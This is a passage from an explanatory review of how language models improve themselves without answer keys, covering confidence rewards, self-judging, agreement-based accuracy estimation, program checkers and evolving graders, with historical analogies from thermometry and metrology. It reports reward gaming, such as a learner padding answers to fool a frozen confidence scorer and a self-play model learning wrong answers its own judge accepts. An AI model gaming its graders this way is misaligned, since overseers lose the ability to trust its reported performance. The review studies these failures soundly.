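Only the first of these needs outside evidence. The second did about as well as the original method and stayed stable, so letting the model keep updating its labels seems to have added risk without much benefit.

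### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident. At each point in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread and averages the result over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D(U\,\|\,p_i).$$

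Here $U$ is the uniform distribution and $p_i$ is the model's prediction at position $i$. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61, whichever token is correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% after training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers brought no gain. The model's confidence also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than it did after ordinary training.

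They also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the learner was ending its answers with an extra problem it had already solved, which raised its score. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the learner.

This is consistent with the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, in which freezing the votes made training more stable. Padding doesn't help a learner against frozen votes, because each vote is a fixed answer to one question. But a frozen scorer gives a score to anything the learner writes, so the learner can keep searching for text that scores well.

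Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and two related rewards on several models. Their results for self-certainty on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, show how much the outcome depends on the model:

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
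| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, already trained heavily on maths | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Whether a run looks successful also depends on the choice of outside measure. With one of the related rewards, Qwen3-4B's score rose over 80 steps from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on a much smaller set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a move from too little confidence to too much. In one example, a model has to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. Before training, it found the right answer, $-13x+3$, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training, it gave the right answer without the repeated rechecking. After 80 steps, it added up the $x$ terms wrongly, answered $-5x+3$ and stopped. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce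 second thoughts, generally became less common during training.

It isn't clear why Zhao and colleagues found training on self-certainty stable while Zhang and colleagues saw it decline within 60 steps. Both groups used the same base model, the same 7,500 problems and similar settings. In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* still treated it as an open question whether rewarding average confidence can produce lasting gains, and proposed using the signal more selectively.

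### New ability or ability already there?

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes these gains as *sharpening*, which means shifting a model towards answers that it already rates highly. On this account, a model has hidden knowledge in the sense that it rates good answers highly but doesn't reliably produce them. Training the model on its own ratings makes those answers easier to produce.

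Recall the imaginary model whose accuracy rose from 54% to 60% when training made it always give its most common answer. Before training, it was right 70% of the time on 60 questions and 30% of the time on the other 40, so with eight tries at every question it would have found at least one right answer to about

$$60\,(1-0.3^8)+40\,(1-0.7^8)\approx 98$$

of the 100 questions. After training it can answer only 60, however often it tries.

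The best evidence for sharpening comes from looking at what changed in the answers. In the first row of the table, Qwen2.5-3B initially got 291 of the MATH500 problems right, but it put 31 of those answers in the wrong format, so they didn't count. After 20 steps it got 289 right, with only one in the wrong format. Its official score had risen by 28 problems, although it was solving two fewer. By step 40 it was solving 261. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives this figure as 235, but according to their own breakdown, that is the number of wrong answers.)

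Something similar probably explains Intuitor's most dramatic result, in which a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, the model had responded to chat-style prompts mostly with repetitive nonsense, so its starting score was a poor measure of how well it could do arithmetic.

Some gains may not depend on the model's judgement. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Shafayat and colleagues used. Its score on MATH500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 27 when rewards were based on majority voting and 29 when they were based on correct answers. Models from other families mostly didn't benefit from random rewards. The majority-voting experiments on this model are therefore weaker evidence about self-grading than they seem.

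Confidence has better support here, because Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made their model collapse, while Intuitor also helped Llama and OLMo models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) mentions contamination (test questions already in the training data) as another possible source of gains, and describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that there is no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

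Training on correct answers may also be mostly sharpening. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which this training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but no more likely to solve it at least once in many tries. The two methods still differ, because an answer key can reward a right answer that the model gives only once in 100 attempts, while a majority vote penalises it.

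The gains on programming tasks after training only on maths are the strongest hint that confidence can produce something new. But these gains might come from a habit the model could already have used, since it increasingly reasoned in words before writing code. Whether an ability is new or was merely hard to bring out may not matter to someone who uses the model, but it matters more for the claim that improvement can sustain itself, because sharpening has an end point. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just 30 AIME questions, accuracy didn't collapse, but the model soon gave the same answer to each question nearly every time, so it could no longer learn from its own votes. It did only slightly better than a simple vote among the original model's answers.

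### Producing a good answer and recognising one

A model can improve itself only as far as it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to check them the generation–verification gap. Self-improvement is most likely to work when checking is easier than solving, as with a sudoku. For some problems, however, models seem to be better at solving than at checking.

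In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models solve 86 AIME problems eight times each and then pick their best answer to each problem. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once for 47 problems but picked it for only 36, failing to recognise a correct solution to the other 11. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash's achieved 43%. Majority voting didn't close the gap.

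Jain also reports that the gap widens as models get better at solving problems, but with only two models this could easily be chance. The results for outside checkers are also fragile. Selection improved by 3.5 percentage points (three problems) with a stronger model as the checker and got worse by 2.3 points (two problems) with a weaker one.

The self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite is Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A small Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% after two rounds, while accuracy measured against the hidden key went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

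A judge's pass rate combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong ones it accepts. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, which gives

$$0.209\times0.964+0.791\times0.651\approx0.716.$$

Nearly all the later rise came from wrong answers, and the judge accepted about 91% of these after training. A frozen copy of the original judge was also much more likely to accept the new wrong answers, so the judge hadn't just become more lenient. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones and no better presented.

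The conditions were unusually favourable to this kind of failure. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at about 84%, and the judge's pass rate was less than nine points above accuracy after training. A pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap has less room to grow when the model is accurate. The flat accuracy is also less striking because rewarding answers by the answer key raised accuracy by only about three points. With a model from another family, Gemma, the judge's pass rate rose misleadingly in three of five runs.

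Zhou found that the judge checked answers much better when it had to write down its own answer first. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. The judge could solve 93% of these problems when it was free to reason, but seeing the answer it was checking seems to have kept it from solving them. Training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer stopped the false passes, though accuracy still barely changed. When a smaller model chose between computer programs, answering first made its judgments slightly worse, probably because most of its own solutions were wrong.

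In that experiment with programs, the gap appeared without any training. When the judge chose among 16 programs for each problem, the rate at which it passed its choices exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points, compared with 20 points when there was a single program. Choosing among 16 raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

Training can narrow the gap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and that they can also judge other models' solutions well.

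### Tasks without a right answer

Stories and summaries rarely have a most common answer to vote for. *SERL* (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning; Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare its own answers instead. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each prompt and judges them in pairs, several times per pair and in both orders. The model earns a reward for each answer according to how many comparisons that answer wins, and another for judgements that agree with its overall ranking, so training also changes how it grades.

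After a few dozen steps, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, had risen from 52.4% to 59.9%. The model's own rewards couldn't have shown this progress, because its four answers are graded only against each other. Apart from a correction for length, the average reward is the same whether all four are excellent or terrible.

Ou and colleagues also ran Self-Rewarding Language Models on the same model, but without the initial human-based examples. The model finished at 51.3%, slightly below where it started. This suggests that those examples were important to the 2024 result, though Ou and colleagues used a different model and had developed a competing method. A method that rewards confidence also made almost no difference, ending at 52.1%.

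Ou and colleagues trained one version of the model on an outside standard, matching the wording of human-written summaries, and it did worst of all at summarizing. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, and GPT-4o preferred SERL's about 99% of the time. But all these results also depend on model judges, and human readers might have preferred some of the shorter summaries.

### Finding a fault and mending it

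A system can grade its work well and still fail to improve it. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors then assessed the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. The agents had found many of the real faults in their own reviews but failed to fix them.

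Two case studies show that grading and acting on the grade can fail separately, though they can't show how common this is. Suppose an agent notices 80% of its faults and can fix a quarter of those, so it removes 20% of its faults. If it noticed every fault, it would still remove only 25%. Better standards wouldn't help this agent much until it got better at fixing the faults it finds.

### People who learn from their own confidence

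People can learn without feedback too. In *Mesolimbic Confidence Signals Guide Perceptual Learning in the Absence of External Feedback*, Matthias Guggenmos and colleagues (2016) had volunteers practise a difficult visual task in a brain scanner without telling them whether they were right. The volunteers rated how confident they were in their answers. Brain areas that usually respond to unexpected rewards also responded when confidence was higher or lower than expected. Volunteers with a stronger response tended to learn more, although that alone doesn't prove the response caused the learning.

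This works only as long as confidence goes with being right. *The Value of Confidence* (2022), by Lena Ptasczynski and colleagues, reports an experiment in which volunteers first learned from rewards which options to choose and then went on choosing without seeing the results. During the second phase, they became more confident and more consistent. In the model that best explained their behaviour, the value of a chosen option changes roughly by

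$$\Delta V=\alpha\,(c-\bar c),$$

where $c$ is the person's confidence in the choice, $\bar c$ is their recent average confidence and $\alpha$ is how fast they learn. If someone wrongly prefers an option with a confidence of 0.8, and their average is 0.6, they will like that option even more the next time. As with majority voting, a mistake can strengthen itself if it is already the favourite.

High confidence can also make people less able to use a correction. In *Confidence Drives a Neural Confirmation Bias*, Max Rollwage and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity while volunteers made a decision and then saw more evidence. Very confident volunteers gave more weight to evidence that supported their decision and almost none to evidence against it.

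Ordinary school tests can have a similar effect. In a 2005 study, Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test without telling them the correct answers. Taking the test helped them remember more overall, but on a later test some repeated wrong answers they had picked up from the first. Andrew Butler and Roediger found in 2008 that students made fewer of these mistakes if they saw the correct answers after the first test.

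## Ways to check a standard without an answer key

Butler and Roediger could show their students the correct answers, but often nobody knows them. People have still chosen between thermometers before they had one they could trust, and found faults in programs whose correct output they didn't know. These methods can find real errors, but which errors each one misses depends on what it assumes.

### Thermometers that agree with each other

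A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury. People need a rule to convert that length into a temperature, and they can't test the rule directly without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang discusses this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of thermometry. The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, compare thermometers that all agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury one reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C.

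In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which fluid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm each mixture should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and testing it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate, which was what De Luc was trying to find.

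In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He varied how he made thermometers of the same type and required only that they give the same reading in the same circumstances, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because the glass expands too, by an amount that depends on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in crystal read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, with two filled at quite different air densities agreeing to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

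Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so two conflicting readings can't both be right. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this assumption, though it is hard to imagine measuring anything without it. Regnault's apparatus even contained a mercury thermometer, the kind he had just rejected, but it measured the temperature of only a small quantity of air in the connecting tubes, so its errors had little effect on the result.

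Comparability can eliminate a type of thermometer, but it can't show that the types that pass are accurate. Identical water thermometers would agree perfectly, even where they read 24 degrees below mercury. Regnault's test was informative because he changed the glass and the density of the air. Running the same AI grader twenty times is more like comparing identical water thermometers, while rewording its instructions or reversing the order of the answers is closer to what Regnault did. Two types of thermometer could also both pass and still disagree, and then the test wouldn't show which was more accurate. When Regnault tried another gas, its readings differed from air's by nearly three degrees at 320°C.

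He also never showed that air expands evenly as it warms. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that scientists had no final proof, since someone could always think of another feature to vary. They had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. People start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The first standard of temperature was how hot things feel. People had some trust in early instruments because the readings roughly agreed with it. But if you warm one hand, cool the other and put both into the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the first and warm to the second. The instrument gives one reading, and people came to trust it over their hands. Later, James Joule and William Thomson used existing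 thermometers to study how gases cool as they expand. The results let them calculate how far an air thermometer departs from a scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance.

This resembles sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, except that experiments with water, steam and gas produce results that nobody chose. The method can still fail, because several poor standards can support each other. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and put the melting point of silver at about 2,600°C. The modern figure is 962°C. His critics were much closer, but according to NYU's notes on a later chapter, Chang thinks each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main advantage was that they agreed with each other. This agreement turned out to be a good reason to believe them, probably because methods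 as different as timing how long a hot object takes to cool and measuring the expansion of air are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

### Three flat plates

Machinists can make a flat surface without one to copy. They coat one metal plate with dye, rub it against another, and scrape down the places where the dye shows contact. With only two plates, this can produce a matching pair in which one bulges and the other is hollow. Machinists avoid this by using three plates and making every pair match, a method the engineer Joseph Whitworth made famous in the nineteenth century.

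Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane. Two plates match if the bumps on one fill the hollows in the other. For a simple bulge or hollow, the three matches require

$$A=-B,\qquad A=-C,\qquad B=-C.$$

The first two equations give $B = C$ and the third gives $B = -C$, so all three heights are zero and the plates are flat.

There is a complication, because placing two plates face to face turns one of them over, which swaps left and right. Suppose each plate has the same twist,

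$$h(x,y)=kxy,$$

so that two opposite corners are high and the other two are low. Swapping left and right changes $kxy$ into $-kxy$, which is exactly what a match requires. All three pairs therefore fit, though none of the plates is flat. Turning one plate by 180° doesn't reveal the twist, because $(-x)(-y)$ is still $xy$. A quarter turn does, since the high corners then meet each other and the plates rock.

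Plates with a more complicated ripple, such as $xy(x^2-y^2)$, still match after a quarter turn but not after an eighth of a turn. If the plates match at every angle, each one must have the same height all the way round any circle about its centre, as a bowl does. The three pairwise matches have already ruled out bowls, so the plates must be flat.

This method is about as close as anyone comes to making a standard from nothing. It works because geometry determines which shapes can match in all these positions, but it also depends on the plates keeping their shape. Chest of Books' *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, from an old workshop manual, calls for hard cast iron with ribs on the back to stop a plate from bending under its own weight. Without the ribs, a plate could pass every comparison in one position and be curved in another.

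### Does the detector work?

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985) to illustrate what he called the *experimenters' regress*. Scientists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves existed, but to know whether a detector was good, they had to know whether it should be detecting waves. So they couldn't tell whether Weber's detectors or his critics' were bad without already knowing whether Weber was right.

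Collins contrasts this with building a type of powerful laser, where the builder knows it works when the beam vaporises concrete. He argues that without such a clear sign, experiments alone can't end a dispute, and scientists settle it partly through persuasion and reputation.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his claim. The critics had calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and their analysis method detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. Some critics then analysed their own data with his method and still found no waves.

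Collins has a point that calibration assumes the artificial pulses are enough like real ones. The same problem arises when someone tests a grader by planting mistakes in the work it marks. The grader may find all of them and still miss kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant.

But another of Franklin's examples doesn't depend on what the waves are like. Weber reported that his detector and one in Rochester had often registered signals at the same moment. His team had misread the time zone of one set of recordings and was comparing signals recorded more than four hours apart. No brief wave could have produced these coincidences, so something in the analysis must have. The scientists didn't need to know whether gravitational waves existed to know one right answer, that there should be no excess of coincidences. Researchers can test an AI judge similarly by giving it two copies of the same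 essay. If it regularly picks the first, it is responding to the order.

When the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves in 2015, they were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges each mark the same large set of answers as right or wrong, and nobody knows which answers are right. How often the judges agree is enough to calculate their accuracy if two assumptions hold. Each judge must be equally likely to err on right and wrong answers, and the judges must err independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

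Let judge $i$ be correct with probability $p_i$. Two judges agree if both are correct or both are mistaken, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j),$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

If the first two judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the first judge and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

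$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

So $2p_1-1$ is 0.8, and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Judges who are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often, because when there are only two options, two judges who are usually wrong usually make the same choice. More unlabelled answers won't help tell these cases apart, but a few answers already known to be right or wrong will. Each one that the first judge marks correctly multiplies the odds of 90% accuracy over 10% by nine, so three in a row multiply them by 729.

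Shared errors are a more serious problem. If all three judges have the same blind spot on 20% of the answers and are perfect on the rest, they always agree. The formula then puts their accuracy at 100%, when it is actually 80%. The result is still misleading if they make their usual independent mistakes outside the blind spot:

| Judge | Accuracy outside the blind spot | True accuracy overall | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
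|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 70% | 56% | 78% |

The blind spot makes every judge worse but raises every estimate, because the judges agree more often.

A fourth judge can sometimes reveal a shared blind spot. Four judges can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of the two pairs' values of $2a-1$. If the judges err independently, all three products are equal. Suppose the fourth judge shares the blind spot and is right 60% of the time elsewhere. The products are then about 0.154, 0.135 and 0.129, so the assumption of independence must be wrong. But if all four judges were equally accurate outside the blind spot, the products would still be equal, and this check would miss it.

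The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients and disagree. It allows each judge to make different kinds of mistakes at different rates. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the method estimates the right answers from each judge's assumed error rates, uses those answers to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It is meant for three or more judges.

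*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses this idea to estimate how reliable several language models are without labelled answers. It then weights each model's vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's estimated accuracy. This is the best weighting if the models err independently. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 2.23, so they narrowly outvote the strongest when they agree.

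The assumption that judges make independent errors is doubtful for language models. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that models with similar training data and designs violate it, and that even a small amount of labelled data greatly improves estimates of a judge's quality. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell relaxed the assumption in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014) by estimating how far the judges' errors depend on each other. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real datasets, but the method needed other assumptions, such as that most judges do better than chance.

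In practice, researchers often add some outside labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language models as judges, too few to determine their accuracy from agreement alone. It started Dawid and Skene's method from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were usually right.

Labelled answers can also correct the results of a single judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the share of answers a judge passes is generally a biased estimate of the share that are right. If people have labelled enough answers to show that the judge passes a fraction $s$ of right answers and $w$ of wrong ones, then the share of right answers in a new batch is

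$$\frac{\text{pass rate}-w}{s-w}.$$

If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and it passes 70% of a new batch, the estimate is that 60% of the batch is right. This works only if the judge's rates stay the same. In Zhou's self-play experiment, combining the judge's rates from before training with its pass rate afterwards would give an accuracy of about 92%, but the actual accuracy was 20%. The rates would have been measured with outside labels, but before the model learned to produce wrong answers that fooled the judge.

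### Programs that check their own output

In the 1980s the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked how someone could trust a program's answer for a particular input without proving the whole program correct. Their *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) describes a checker that can run the program on other inputs. The checker should accept the answer if the program is correct, and very probably find a fault if the answer is wrong. Its task must also be easier than solving the problem again, since a second solution might repeat the same mistake.

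One of their examples concerns networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks are the same if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the program reports that networks $G$ and $H$ are different. The checker can test this without solving the problem itself. It secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is the same as $G$. The answer should be yes if the checker picked $G$ and no if it picked $H$. If the networks are different, a correct program always gives the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no clue about which one was picked, so the program has only a one in two chance of giving the expected answer. After ten rounds, a program whose report was false has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing.

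Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990) that a program can sometimes even help to correct itself. Suppose it should compute a linear function, one for which

$$f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y).$$

An example of a linear function is $f(x)=7x$ in arithmetic that wraps round at 101, as hours wrap round at 12. The tester repeatedly picks $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether the program's outputs $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ add up to $P(x+y)$. If the true failure rate $\delta$ is below 2/9, then some linear function matches the program on at least a fraction $1-2\delta$ of all inputs. For example, a program with a true failure rate of 1% matches a linear function on at least 98% of inputs.

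The limit of 2/9 matters because a program can fail only two tests in nine and still be far from every linear function. One such program rounds every number to the nearest multiple of three, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large power of three. It matches the function $f(x)=x$ on only a third of inputs, and no other linear function fits it better.

Once a program has passed, the same property can repair its remaining errors. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of inputs, and one of these is $x=12$. Asking for $P(12)$ again will just produce the same wrong answer. Instead, the user can pick a random number $r$ and calculate

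$$P(12+r)-P(r).$$

For a linear function, $f(12+r) - f(r)$ equals $f(12)$. Each of $12+r$ and $r$ is equally likely to be any number, so each has a 1% chance of being an input the program gets wrong, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user does this five times with a new random $r$ each time and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in 10,000. The random shift replaces a question the program gets wrong with two that it probably gets right, which asking a language model the same question repeatedly does not do.

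The test can't identify *which* linear function the program computes. A program that calculates $8x$ passes every time, and so does one that always outputs zero. The correction method would then fix occasional errors but still give values of the wrong function. One known value is enough to identify the right function. If $f(1)=7$, then $f(2)$ must be 14, $f(3)$ must be 21, and so on. The program might be wrong at 1, so the user should compare 7 with the corrected value, $P(1+r)-P(r)$.

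These guarantees also require the program to answer a question the same way regardless of earlier questions. The bigger limitation is that few standards have a property as useful as linearity. A judge comparing two essays should choose the other label when the essays' labels are swapped, but a judge that always prefers the longer essay would also pass that test.

### Looking for labels that fit together

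Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a similar idea to tasks where the only known structure is very simple. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a language model that has learned only from text and a set of unlabelled claims. It looks for true-or-false labels that make sense together according to the model. For a set of labelled claims $D$, the score is

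$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big)-I(D).$$

The first part is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

ICM begins by randomly labeling about eight claims. At each step it chooses a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. The model can then train on the finished labels.

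Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair be true, so calling the first and third true is as consistent as calling the second and fourth true. Similarly, three judges' agreements fit both good judges and bad ones. Which pair of claims the model calls true depends on its existing idea of "harmless".

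The results were close to those from learning with reference labels:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, each example's reference label came from one person, which may be why ICM did better. In the fourth row, people scored only about 60%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

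Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision is already in the model, which learned from an enormous amount of human text. They prove that a model trained on data like the task's gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind, but stress that this doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in general. In one experiment, a very small model rated solutions by GPT-5 that were either honest or deliberately wrong but convincing. The wrong ones fooled it when it rated solutions separately. Checking how well solutions to related problems fitted together worked better, presumably because convincing mistakes made separately don't form a consistent pattern.

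ICM can't find an idea that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

It can also find the wrong idea. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Labels for "liberal" and "conservative" can be just as coherent as labels for "true" and "false". The methods were also about as confident on political questions with no factual answer as on maths.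 If nobody has correct labels for the real task, such failures may go unnoticed.

Coherence may explain less of the original results than it seems to. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to those results with much simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The post reports that showing the model examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between no examples and many correct ones. Evidently much of the benefit came from showing the model what kind of task it was doing. The post also reports that correct labels had a clearer advantage with about 30,000 training examples than with 2,000, probably because the model was then learning something new.

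Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the misconceptions test gave the method part of the answer key it was meant to do without. The test's consistency rule grouped together answers that were all true or all false, even when they contradicted each other. When they ran ICM itself on the task of choosing replies, using settings they had confirmed with Wen and colleagues, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak required correct labels. Qiu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their small model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46%.

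### What the methods borrow

All these methods need independence, known structure or a few known answers, and having more of one reduces the need for the others. For a linear function in arithmetic that wraps round at 101, one known value determines the other 100. If the function could be any table of numbers, each known value would determine only itself. If three judges err independently, a few labelled answers are enough to show that they are better than chance, but if their errors may overlap, checking them takes enough labelled answers to reveal a shared blind spot.

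A self-improving system could run Regnault's comparisons or collect its own measurements, but it can't establish that its judges err independently just by asking them. Similarly, in the result about corrupted rewards, the agent could find the true rewards only if it knew a limit on how many of its sources were corrupt.

The rarer the faults are, the more answers a system needs to check by some means other than its usual judges. If all the judges share a blind spot on 20% of answers, checking 14 random answers this way gives a 95% chance of including at least one from the blind spot. If the blind spot covers only 1% of answers, the same chance requires checking about 300.

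## Systems that revise their own graders, and how to test them

Most self-improving systems keep the same grader throughout. A few recent ones replace or retrain theirs, and these come closest to setting their own standard and checking whether it is right. Four of the five discussed here rely on labelled answers or an outside score, though they use them in different ways.

### Graders that have to win their place

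*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better agents in which the graders evolve too. Each version of the system is a set of editable programs. For writing scientific papers, for example, the set includes a writer, a reviewer and an agent that edits the code.

The search runs in stages. During each stage, one reviewer stays frozen and marks every paper, so scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the system tests edited reviewers on an anchor, a set of papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. For other tasks, the anchor is a set of Olympiad proofs marked by humans or code changes that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it does better on the anchor.

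The comparison allows for luck. If a reviewer gets $S$ anchor cases right and $F$ wrong, the system scores it by a low percentile of

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F),$$

a distribution that shows how plausible each level of true accuracy is after those results. At the 5th percentile, a reviewer with 8 right out of 10 scores 0.53, while one with 80 right out of 100 scores about 0.73. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within $\eta$ of a reviewer's accuracy on the whole anchor, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most $2\eta$.

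After replacing a reviewer, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and regrades old papers when the search returns to them. In a trial without this step, the ranking of agents barely changed, so the new reviewer would have had little influence.

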